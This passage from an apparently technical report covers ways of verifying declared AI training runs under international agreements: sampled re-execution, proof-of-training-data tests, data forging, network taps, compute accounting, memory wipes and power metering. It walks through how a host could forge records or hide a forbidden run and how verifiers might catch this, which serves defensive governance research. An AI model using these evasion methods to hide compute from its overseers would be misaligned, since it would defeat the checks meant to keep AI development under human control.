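The host also has to store the checkpoints until the draw, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 50 petabytes. Saving a tenth as many would take only 5 petabytes, but each segment would be ten times as long, and the same 300 checks would use 30% as much compute as the run itself. Shavit expects hosts to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, so storing more checkpoints is probably better than rerunning longer segments.

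Random re-execution is therefore a practical way to catch a host that falsified a good part of its record, but it will probably miss a falsified stretch of only a few minutes. To find one that short, the verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

### From proof-of-learning to proof of training data

Sampled re-execution of training began as a way to settle ownership disputes. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that a company could prove it had trained a model that someone else claimed. The method was also meant to let a developer check training it had outsourced to computers it did not control.

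In this scheme, the trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, records the settings and the data points used in each step, and hashes those data points. The verifier first uses a standard statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. If training began from an existing model instead, that model needs its own proof. For each pass through the data, the verifier then re-runs the segments in which the weights moved most. Honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to detect among the largest updates.

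The trainer can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular batches. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier who re-ran 3% of the steps in each of five passes would see about 14% of the dataset. That is a lot to reveal for a company that treats its data as a trade secret, which is one reason to use a sealed cluster.

Jia and colleagues considered a thief who wants to fake a proof with less computing than the training took and who doesn't know the trainer's random choices. A host under inspection is a much stronger opponent because it did the training and has the true record to start from. It may also be willing to use twice the computing to hide a forbidden run. Shavit defined this harder problem as "proof of training transcript". A solution must accept nearly every true transcript, require little work from the verifier, and make a passing forgery take as much computing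 as possible. He left the problem unsolved but noted that the host has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. She can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

Other researchers soon showed that forged records could pass the early proof-of-learning checks.

In response, Choi and colleagues set out a set of tests for what they call proof of training data. One measure ties the run to its dataset by having the host hash all its training data and derive the run's random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model receives the data. If the host later changes even one character of the declared dataset, it gets a different seed and a completely different data order that no longer matches the checkpoints. Because the starting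 weights must also come from the seed, the host cannot begin the official record with a half-trained model.

Another test relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues. Just after training on a passage, a language model predicts it better than comparable text outside its training data, and this advantage then slowly fades. They measure the advantage as the average error on text that the host kept out of training minus the error on the passage. The verifier calculates it for a sample of the declared data at several checkpoints. If the host told the truth, the advantage should peak at the checkpoint directly after the segment in which the host says the passage appeared.

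They tried this on a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1 billion weights and whose developer, EleutherAI, had released the exact data order. The peaks appeared where they should, and became clearer in larger models. Choi and colleagues then falsified records of GPT-2 runs in several ways:

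- When they joined the records of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before it.
- When they inserted invented checkpoints, the expected peaks were missing, even though the test used only 1% of the data.
- When they secretly added data to one segment, the memory test found nothing, because a verifier cannot test for data she doesn't have. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it on the declared data gave a clearly different result.
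- When they left out part of the declared data, an estimate from 1% of the data consistently separated honest segments from false ones, even when only 5% was missing.

To estimate how much of the declared data is missing from training, the verifier measures how much the model's advantage grew on each piece of held-back text and marks the level that only the lowest tenth fall below. If the model trained on all the declared data, very few pieces of it should fall below that mark. If the host skipped half the data, the skipped pieces behave like held-back text, so about 5% of the declared data falls below the mark. Dividing 5% by 10% gives one half. The result is an upper limit on the missing share, so a high value is a reason to retrain the segment but does not by itself prove that data is missing.

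Choi and colleagues estimate that these new tests, not counting re-execution, take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They assume that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. If the estimate held for the invented run above, the verifier could test all 10,000 segments and re-execute 300 using a little over 4% of the run's compute. She could reserve some of the 300 for segments that looked odd.

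These tests are rules of thumb, which Choi and colleagues offer as a first proposal for others to attack. The tests cannot detect small additions, so they would miss a few copyrighted books or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain input). The peaks also seem to weaken near the end of a run.

The most serious gap is in reinforcement learning. The model generates its training data during the run, so the host cannot commit to the data beforehand, and the defence that ties the seed to the dataset fails. In principle, the host could still commit to each set of the model's attempts, or rollouts, as it appears, and the verifier could re-run the updates that followed. But she would lose the assurance that only one dataset fits the checkpoints. The OpenAI run that METR is to examine uses reinforcement learning.

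These checks would not expose every doctored record. Re-execution can reveal a missing dataset, because the declared data will not lead to the reported weights, and the check on the starting weights can reveal a run that began earlier than the host admits. Neither would reveal that the host had deleted an unfavorable safety test result, because the deletion does not change the weights. The verifier could learn of the deletion only if the host had committed to the test results when it produced them, or if something outside the host's control had recorded the test.

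### Forged records and honest noise

A forger can try to exploit a tolerance for small differences. In what researchers call data forging, a model's owner presents a record that replaces the real training data with other data that leads to almost the same weights, and blames the small difference on rounding. If that worked, a company could claim it had never trained on somebody's private data, and an AI host could hide a forbidden dataset.

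In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) checked whether the difference looks like rounding. They trained four small models, recomputed the training steps ten times, and recorded the largest gap between honest repetitions. Then they applied published forging methods to the same runs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest repetitions differed by about one millionth at most. When the forger had to replace a whole batch of data, the forgery had an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest gap. A verifier who first measures the normal noise and sets her tolerance accordingly would reject it.

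The margin shrinks when developers use less precise arithmetic to save time. In one common 16-bit format, a wholly forged batch stood out by a factor of only about 100. Some forgeries that changed a single example produced differences almost 100,000 times the honest noise, but in the 16-bit format some were no larger than the noise. The check is therefore much more reliable for large substitutions than for a single document. These results also come from models with at most 5.7 million weights. Errors did not grow with model size within that range, but they might in a model with many billions of weights trained on thousands of chips.

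A badly chosen tolerance can also make an honest host fail inspection. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on her own chip and sets this as the limit. A truthful record from another type of chip can differ by as much as 10⁻⁶ and would fail. A tolerance of zero, which some researchers favor because the same software on the same hardware can repeat a calculation exactly, could cause the same problem. Suliman and colleagues got a difference of zero when they switched off the automatic tuning and used the original type of chip, but not when they compared two types. The verifier should therefore either obtain the host's type of chip or measure the noise between the two types before the first inspection.

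### Fingerprinting the network traffic

A transcript can be internally consistent and still have nothing to do with the chips in the building, so something has to connect the two. In Shavit's design, firmware takes a snapshot of a chip's memory, and the host must produce a transcript that matches it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 proposal for network taps by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses network traffic instead.

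The taps are devices on the network cables that hash the traffic for the verifier without interpreting it. By default they sit on the links into and out of a group of servers. Tapping the links between the servers is optional and harder, because those links carry far more data. The host receives a copy of the hashes and recalculates them to check that the verifier's device is not leaking secrets. The host also keeps the traffic and a list of claims about which stretch of hashes belongs to which job.

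The verifier picks the traffic that the host must produce in a sealed room. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster rebuilds the files from the traffic and reruns the computation, and the result leaves the room only if all of them agree. Fast chips that nobody fully trusts may do the heavy arithmetic, but they receive only the inputs, so they cannot simply return the result the host claimed.

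This gives the verifier evidence the host did not write. It also lets her recheck old traffic with better software, so a host that wants to cheat has to guess what future checks will be able to find.

The design needs stricter re-execution, so it aims for a replay that matches the original to the last bit. If the replay were only approximately right, a host could hide information in the small differences, and the clusters might disagree about an honest record. A reader of the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact replay is impractical across a whole training system, because the frameworks, mathematical libraries, communication between chips, custom code and data pipeline would all have to behave identically every time. Much of this software belongs to vendors who do not let others change it, and any update could break the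 match. Since honest and forbidden work would bear the same burden, the reader expected both to move to unmonitored hardware.

Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal when a finished model answers questions. He had run the same requests repeatedly, even on different machines, and found that true randomness came only from operations that race one another to finish. The verifier mostly needs to know the order in which the chips added their numbers. The reader accepted this for finished models but still argued that training is harder, because exact repetition is not the default there and each step depends on the last. Cankaya also suggested starting with finished models and relying on audits of completed models until training verification is ready.

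The objection holds for training, though mainly against exact replay. Each training step depends on the last, but the verifier can start from any checkpoint, and the tests of Choi and colleagues do not require exact equality. A verifier could accept approximate replay for training segments and demand exact replay only for traffic that leaves the building. Someone would still have to work out how much hidden information the approximately replayed segments could carry.

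### What exists and what is only designed

Researchers have tried out several parts of the check separately, mostly at small scale.

| Part of the check | Built or tested | Designed only |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled steps | Choi and colleagues retrained segments of a model with 124 million weights | The same for a run on thousands of chips |
| Cheap tests on every segment | Choi and colleagues tested language models of up to 1 billion weights | A version for reinforcement learning |
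| Snapshots inside the chip | Many chips already have some of the security features | Shavit's logging firmware and a transcript check that is hard to fool |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telephone companies use taps that copy traffic | A hashing tap that two rival states could both accept |
| Exact replay | A slow proof of concept for one finished model with 4 billion weights | Replay of a whole training system |
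| Sealed room | Nuclear arms researchers built devices that examine secret data on warheads and report only pass or fail | Three clusters from rival parties that check AI work |

The taps may be closer to use than the table suggests, because the physics is simple and Cankaya thinks most components are already on sale. But he lists basic questions as open, including whether passive copying works at the speeds of the fastest links and how to install the devices securely. For training, the taps would have to enclose an entire cluster or monitor the enormous traffic between its chips, probably by sampling it. People would also have to try seriously to break all these schemes before a state could rely on them.

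### What an honest showcase run would pass

An honest showcase run passes all of these tests. The host did train the declared model on the declared data. Its files match their commitments, the re-executed segments fall within the tolerance, the model has memorized the expected passages at each point in training, and any snapshot from the chips that did the work can be traced to the transcript. The verifier could re-execute all 10,000 segments, using as much compute as the run itself, and still learn nothing about a second run.

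Shavit acknowledges this when he encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, which would show that the method works but would not prove that a company had trained no other models. Taps inside a data centre would also record the traffic of a second run on any servers they enclosed, but they record nothing at a site unknown to the verifier. In the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya agreed that finding such sites is a separate problem that has to come first. At known data centres, a second run would have used chip-hours that the declared work does not explain.

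## Counting the chips' work to see whether another run would fit

In compute accounting, the verifier checks for such a second run by working out how many chip-hours the host had, subtracting the hours that the declared work needed, and asking whether another run would fit into the rest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the host to do this accounting itself and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

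The verifier can't rely on the host's figure for how many chip-hours the declared run took, because a host with something to hide would overstate it. But she can check how much arithmetic the run required, since re-execution links the declared code and data to the checkpoints. She therefore counts the operations and converts them into chip-hours. If a showcase run really occupied 140 million chip-hours, the host could not also have used those hours for a hidden run. It can hide a second run only in hours that the verifier wrongly credits to the first or cannot explain at all.

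### From operations to chip-hours

Of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the simplest uses one formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Declared operations are the FLOP that the model's arithmetic required. Peak operations are the FLOP a chip could do in an hour if it never waited, and utilization is the share of that peak used for the model's arithmetic.

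A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days has 216 million chip-hours available. The host declares one training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In its H100 datasheet, NVIDIA (2023) lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit number format common in training. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA (2024) version, such figures assume sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero, and are halved without it. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the correct peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.56 × 10^18 an hour. A verifier who used the listed figure would underestimate the hours the host needed by half. She also has to know which format each part of the run used, because the chip works twice as fast in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones.

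At 40% utilization, the declared run accounts for 140 million chip-hours, leaving 76 million. At the same utilization, the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for a second run of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the size of the declared one.

The verifier also has to establish the total and the peak without relying on the host. To measure the total, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server and protecting them with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The total should be one of the easier things to measure, because the industry already bills by the chip-hour. For the peak, they suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips, or stripping a chip down layer by layer and scanning it. The manufacturer's word may not be enough if the manufacturer is from the same country as the host and could be colluding with it.

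### What utilization counts

Chips run well below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Baker and colleagues say that chips reach between below 1% and around 90% of their peak, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. Citing a 2024 source, they describe about 50% as commonly achieved in training.

These figures depend on whether repeated operations count. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to adjust the model. Storing all those results takes a lot of memory, and fetching them can take longer than recomputing them, so developers often discard some and compute them again. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts each operation once, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts the repeats.

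If the forward part is a third of the arithmetic and the software repeats all of it, the chips perform four operations for every three that count towards the model. In the example, an MFU of 40% would correspond to an HFU of 53%, and the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations for a run of 2 × 10^26.

A verifier who estimated the chips' total operations, for instance from their power draw, would find an excess of 6.7 × 10^25 and could not tell from the total whether it was recomputation or a second job. For such estimates, Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement cap the number of hardware operations per model operation. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient. Finished models answering questions normally repeat no operations, so their hardware and model operation counts are the same.

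The formula above avoids the problem by using MFU. Recomputation lowers the utilization, so the formula allows the host more hours for the same run. The host may then blame recomputation for suspiciously low utilization, but the verifier can check whether the code she re-executes discards and recomputes intermediate results.

### When the assumed utilization is wrong

The verifier can confirm the number of operations fairly closely through replay, but she has to estimate the utilization. In the example, the room left for a second run is the cluster's peak capacity (7.7 × 10^26 FLOP over the 90 days) times the utilization, minus the declared run. Each percentage point of assumed utilization adds 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to that room, about three times the compute used to train PaLM.

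| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left | Room for a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 160 million | 56 million | 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 140 million | 76 million | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 112 million | 104 million | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90% | 62 million | 154 million | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

Suppose an honest host achieved only 35% utilization, perhaps because its engineers were less experienced or its network was slow, and its declared run took 160 million chip-hours. A verifier who assumes 50% would calculate that the run needed only 112 million, so the other 48 million would appear to have been used for something else. At 50% utilization, a host could train a model with 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP using those chip-hours. The honest host could not explain the gap with records of other work, because it did no other work.

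If the verifier's figure is too low, she credits the host with hours it never needed. Suppose the host can secretly reach 60% while she still assumes 50%. The declared run took 94 million chip-hours, but she accepts 112 million, so the host could have used the other 19 million for a hidden run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving a gap in the account.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier err on the high side when estimating utilization, since a false alarm can be investigated but a hidden run that fits the account would go unnoticed. To protect honest hosts, they propose that she assume the best utilization anyone achieves in practice on similar work and clusters, rather than a theoretical maximum, and refine that figure by modelling the hardware. She could also help a struggling host reach the assumed figure. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the host in the example would save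 about $96 million by raising its utilization from 35% to 50%, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it could pay for the help. Rival states may not like to transfer technology in this way, although the transfer would bring limited gains if most developers already train at around 50%. Unexpected patterns in the chips' power use might reveal a host that does better than the assumption.

The verifier could also use replay to measure directly how fast the declared code runs, by re-executing a segment with the host's original code on the same type of chip and timing it. She would still have to compare that speed with the speed of the best known code, because a host could declare a slow program and use a fast one. Baker and colleagues note that a host may have to submit two versions of the code anyway, one that the verifier can check easily and another that runs at the claimed original speed.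 She would test that both give sufficiently similar outputs.

### Repeated and padded work

Honest hosts also repeat work for reasons other than saving memory. A run that crashes has to redo everything since its last checkpoint. If the 100,000 chips save a checkpoint every 14.4 minutes, a crash wastes 7.2 minutes on average, or 12,000 chip-hours, and 300 crashes would waste 3.6 million. The repeated work doesn't add to the operations that count towards the model. The host should declare each crash when it happens, so the verifier can check whether the next checkpoint commitment arrives correspondingly late.

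Padding is dishonest repetition. The host enlarges the declared work so that it explains more hours than the chips spent on it. A verifier can guard against this in several ways:

- She counts the operations herself instead of accepting a total. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating them from the declared model, data and code, or re-executing portions while a software profiler or the chip's own counters keep track.
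- She credits identical work only once. If two committed segments start from the same weights and use the same data and settings, the host needed to compute only one of them.
- She credits a result with the least arithmetic that would have produced it. If a program performs a calculation and never uses the outcome, those operations explain nothing.

This last rule will sometimes be unfair to sloppy programmers, so an agreement would need to let a host show that its wasteful code really ran.

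Other kinds of evidence depend on confirming that the declared computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that it did, because a power meter cannot confirm it.

### Customers, experiments and idle chips

A company that trains a model of this size also runs experiments, serves customers and repairs broken machines. The host has to declare all of this, because any chip-hours it leaves out could have gone to a hidden run. Suppose the host in the example attributes 40 million of its remaining 76 million chip-hours to customer services, 20 million to experiments and 16 million to chips that were idle or under repair.

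Customer services are the hardest to check, because the amount of work done in a chip-hour varies widely. To produce each token of an answer, a chip must read all the model's weights from memory. According to NVIDIA, an H100 reads 3 trillion bytes a second. Each weight takes two bytes in 16-bit numbers and requires about two operations. A chip that answers one request at a time therefore performs about 3 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. If it answers 100 requests together, it reads the weights once for all of them and does about 100 times as much arithmetic in roughly the same time, which brings it to about 30% of its peak.

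*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current a chip draws can reveal training that uses this spare capacity alongside declared question-answering.

A wrong utilization estimate matters more for services than for training. If the host's customer service used 40 million chip-hours at 10% utilization and the verifier assumed 20%, she would be unable to account for 20 million of them. Training uses chips much more fully, and at 40% utilization those 20 million chip-hours would be enough for 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the arithmetic of the entire customer service.

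*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a design for hashing a data centre's traffic, argues that a verifier who successfully re-executes enough samples can be confident that the host had no time or spare computing power for hidden workloads. This follows only if the confirmed work needed most of the cluster's capacity. Re-executing an answer shows that the declared model produced it, but a chip that produced only that answer could have done much other work as well.

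The verifier therefore needs to know how many requests each chip handled at once, known as the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists adding unreported requests to a batch as one way a host could hide computation. Its exact replay of finished models works only if the verifier knows the batch size and settings such as the chip type and software. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number each time the model runs. Changing the batch size usually altered the rounding errors in the answers, so if the host reports a false number, an exact replay should often fail to match.

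That trace is sometimes missing. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chip was reading in prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the first one, so the rounding can at best show how many requests shared the chip. To find out what they were, the verifier would have to re-execute the whole batch. Cankaya's experiments tested how exactly computations can be replayed, and he did not try to account for a cluster's capacity.

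Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that doesn't depend on such records. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model, while chips that run a model for customers send out only text. The verifier could allow fast communication within groups of, for example, 128 chips and limit each group's outside connection to what text requires. A host that left half of its customer-serving chips idle could then not easily combine them for a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code.

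The groups would still have to be small. At 40% utilization, 128 H100 chips can perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than GPT-3 took to train. Services that receive video also need much more incoming data than a chatbot, so a strict limit on that data would be harder to maintain. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across distant sites could let a host combine many small groups of chips.

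Experiments pose a different problem, because there may be thousands of them and their code is seldom tuned for speed. The verifier can check a sample, but the chance of drawing each experiment should be proportional to its chip-hours, since a single large entry could conceal a run. If 10% of the 20 million chip-hours were false, 29 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If all 29 entries passed, the false ones would probably total less than 2 million chip-hours, but 2 million is still enough to train a model the size of PaLM.

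Some clusters also run non-AI work, such as scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts move this work to other kinds of chips where possible. Otherwise the verifier would need a replay method suited to simulations, a way to recognise them from their code or traffic, or open access if the work isn't sensitive. She cannot leave chips out of the compute account on the host's word, because she would not know how their hours were used.

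*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to automate the whole declaration. A secure processor attached to each chip would issue a receipt for every job, and the host would show that the receipts add up to the total capacity of its data centres without revealing the jobs. The processors would also confirm when chips were idle or offline, and a month's receipts for simulations could be combined into a single statement that a set of chips did no AI work. Receipts that counted only operations would never add up to total capacity, because the invented cluster could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at its peak and no real workload comes near that. The receipts would also have to record how long each job occupied a chip.

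Without such processors, the host could make its idle time easier to verify by switching off the racks it doesn't need and letting the verifier seal them. She could then take those hours out of the total.

### Wiping the memory

The verifier can also try to interrupt a hidden run by making the host erase all of a cluster's memory, including any training progress stored there. The declared run can then reload a checkpoint that the host has already committed to. A hidden run would need a copy from somewhere else, and network taps could record its arrival.

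To check the erasure, the verifier sends each machine a short random key. The machine uses the key to compute a long series of values, each dependent on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them. The verifier then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations, allowing too little time for the machine to recompute them. The machine can answer correctly only if the values are stored in its memory, which leaves no space for anything else.

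Engineers have begun to test this. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the blog of the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes how the method overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached disk. The team then timed the calculations on a server processor and an Nvidia H200 chip. A naive version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes. Splitting the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel cut the estimate to 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's much larger GB200 system. The 43-minute figure is projected from smaller tests and was corrected after an earlier version missed part of the security requirement.

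If a wipe took the same time on the example cluster, daily wipes would use about 6.5 million chip-hours, or 3% of the total, and weekly wipes about 0.4%.

The 43 minutes don't include the disks, where a host would normally keep its checkpoints. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill because it slowed down sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Samdorey raises the possibility of keeping storage apart from the computing trays. The verifier also has to wipe everything at once, or the host could preserve data by moving it between devices during the wipe. Up to a gigabyte per system may be impossible to erase. In a cluster of 12,500 servers, that could add up to more than 12 terabytes, enough to hold a very large model, so she would have to inspect what remained.

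*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps. It says nobody seems to have shown that a timed question over a network can be used to distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. If it can't, a server might pass by fetching the answer from the one beside it.

The same draft covers resource accounting in only a few sentences and refers to experiments by others that had not yet been published. The verifier would simulate how much memory, memory traffic and arithmetic the declared work should use, then compare this with the number of tokens or training updates the cluster produced. The pilot in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of H200 chips. These projects test only parts of the accounting. Testing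 all of it together would need a working cluster with mixed jobs, in which one team hid a run and another tried to find the missing chip-hours.

### How much may stay unexplained

No real account will balance exactly, so the parties have to agree on a margin. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post about restricting reinforcement learning, suggests accounting for more than 95% of computation. Developers could then secretly use at most 5% to generate rollouts. On the example cluster, 5% is 10.8 million chip-hours. A host that used them for ordinary training at 40% utilization could train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the compute used to train PaLM.

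Whether this is too much depends on the rule. If the agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP and the verifier assumes 50% utilization, a violation needs 56 million chip-hours, so she can tolerate a gap of up to 26% of the example cluster's time. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a violation needs only 5.6 million chip-hours, and a gap of 2.6% is too large. It makes more sense to set the margin in chip-hours, based on the size of the forbidden run, because a fixed percentage allows more unexplained chip-hours as the cluster grows.

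A host that used its full 5% margin in each of four 90-day periods could continue the same run across all four and reach 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If it had ten such clusters and could combine their spare time, it would reach ten times as much. The verifier should therefore carry unexplained hours forward and add them up across sites.

Rules about how a host uses its models are much harder to check this way. Generating rollouts for a forbidden reinforcement learning run is the same kind of computation as answering customers, and a host could run a permitted model for a forbidden purpose without exceeding its declared hours. In his system overview, Cankaya considers this last case the hardest violation to detect, and he expects that totals of training compute, or the split between training and use, will not be enough. He also asks readers of the draft what scale of evasion would matter,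 which negotiators would need to know before choosing a margin.

Whatever margin they choose will become looser over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halved every year. In three years, a hidden run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 1.2 × 10^26 today. To hold the host to the same capability, the verifier would have to cut the margin from 5% to about 0.6%. Baker and colleagues report that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so an honest cluster could exceed a 0.6% margin through ordinary daily variation.

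## Checking the count against energy use

The verifier can check the host's declared chip-hours against the cluster's electricity use. A busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one, so she can calculate from the declaration how much electricity the cluster should have used and compare the result with a meter reading. A sealed meter is harder to falsify than a log, because the host can change its reading only by changing the current that flows through it.

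### Where to put the meter

A few meters can measure everything together, or a great many can each measure a small part. Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre. Measuring each chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. For the example cluster of 100,000 chips, at eight chips to a server, the levels compare like this:

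| Meter on | What it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The site's incoming supply | A few standard meters | Which part of the power went to chips, and in which hall |
| The substation that feeds one hall | One set of meters per hall | Which racks in the hall were busy |
| A rack or server | Up to 12,500 meters | Which of the server's chips did the work |
| A single chip | 100,000 probes or built-in devices | The work of any chip without a probe |

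A site meter also measures the energy used by cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors, so the verifier has to estimate their share and subtract it, which adds error. Chip-level probes avoid this, but a host has good reason to dislike them, because researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing two practices from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the devices on site under the host's supervision, and the host could examine a random sample of them for functions nobody had agreed to.

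### What the total shows

In the example, the declared run explains 140 million of the cluster's 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose the host says that the chips stood idle for the other 76 million. The predicted electricity use is:

energy = busy chip-hours × power of a busy chip + idle chip-hours × power of an idle chip

Assume that a working chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and that an idle one draws 0.5. A real verifier would measure both figures on site by running known work on some racks while others stood idle. If the host's claim is true, the meter should show 234 gigawatt-hours (GWh), with 196 from working chips and 38 from idle ones. If every chip worked the whole time, it would show 302 GWh. A false claim of idleness on this scale would be obvious, because the extra 68 GWh would be hard to explain.

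Smaller violations are harder to detect. At these rates, 1.1 million chip-hours use about 1 GWh more when the chips are busy than when they are idle, so an error of 5 GWh, about 2% of the prediction, could hide 5.6 million busy chip-hours. That is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization. Idle power also varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that an idle Nvidia A100, an older chip, drew 63 to 96 watts, depending on whether it had just finished heavy work and what it held in memory. Over 76 million idle hours, a 33-watt difference comes to 2.5 GWh.

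A host with a hidden run would probably not claim that its chips were idle. It could say that they were answering customers' requests, and the energy total would do little to contradict it. Serving customers may draw somewhat less power than training. Cloud data cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) put power use at about 3% below the limit for training and 21% below it for answering requests. But suppose a chip serving customers averages 1.1 kilowatts. If all 76 million hours went to customers, the cluster would use about 280 GWh. It would use the same amount if 51 million of those hours went to a hidden training run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the chips idled for the rest. An honest host that forgot to declare some of its customer work would also produce this reading.

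### From energy to operations

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of the meter, which skips the chip-hours and estimates the arithmetic directly:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is the power the chips draw at time t, in watts, and e is the number of operations they perform per joule at that moment. The integral adds up the product of the two over the whole period. The verifier would then compare the total with the declared operations, after allowing for a permitted amount of recomputation.

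The energy per operation, e, is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travels and the chip's clock speed, which the host can change. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that in tests on one A100, the format alone changed e by a factor of 13.5. One joule was enough for about 51 billion operations in the least efficient combination of format and values, and 1.3 trillion in the most efficient.

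The same work turns this uncertainty into a limit on what a host could hide. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

- energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b
- time limit: (1 − h) × g

A declared operation plausibly uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. The term b accounts for uncertainty about idle power, and g is how much faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format. Declared work makes hidden work harder to detect, because the verifier must accept any energy reading that the declared work could produce at r_high per operation. But declared work also leaves the chip less time for hidden work.

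With 16-bit declared work on the A100, the energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, b was about 0.26 and g was 2. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work greater than everything the chip could do in the declared format. This bound is pessimistic because it gives the host every advantage at once. The researchers also built pairs of real runs, one honest and one cheating, that used the same total energy. In these pairs, the cheating run hid work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

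If the verifier re-executes the declared work and knows the clock speed at which it originally ran, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Without the clock speed, re-execution barely lowers the bound. No method of measuring clock speed from outside is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. If the verifier can also assume that the hidden work is real model arithmetic, which uses about five times as much energy as multiplying zeros, the bound falls to 0.071. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it further, to 0.059.

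Even if that best case held for the example cluster, which nobody has tested, the verifier could not rule out 4.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, three times what a 5% margin in chip-hours would allow. The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would widen the bound.

Baker and colleagues suggest a less demanding version, in which the energy reading gives a list of possible explanations, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was answering requests. The host then shows results matching one of them. When servers differ, the verifier should accept only combinations that make reasonably efficient use of the machines. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. A host that claimed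 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second could have done twice as much of each by swapping the jobs.

### Matching the pattern over time

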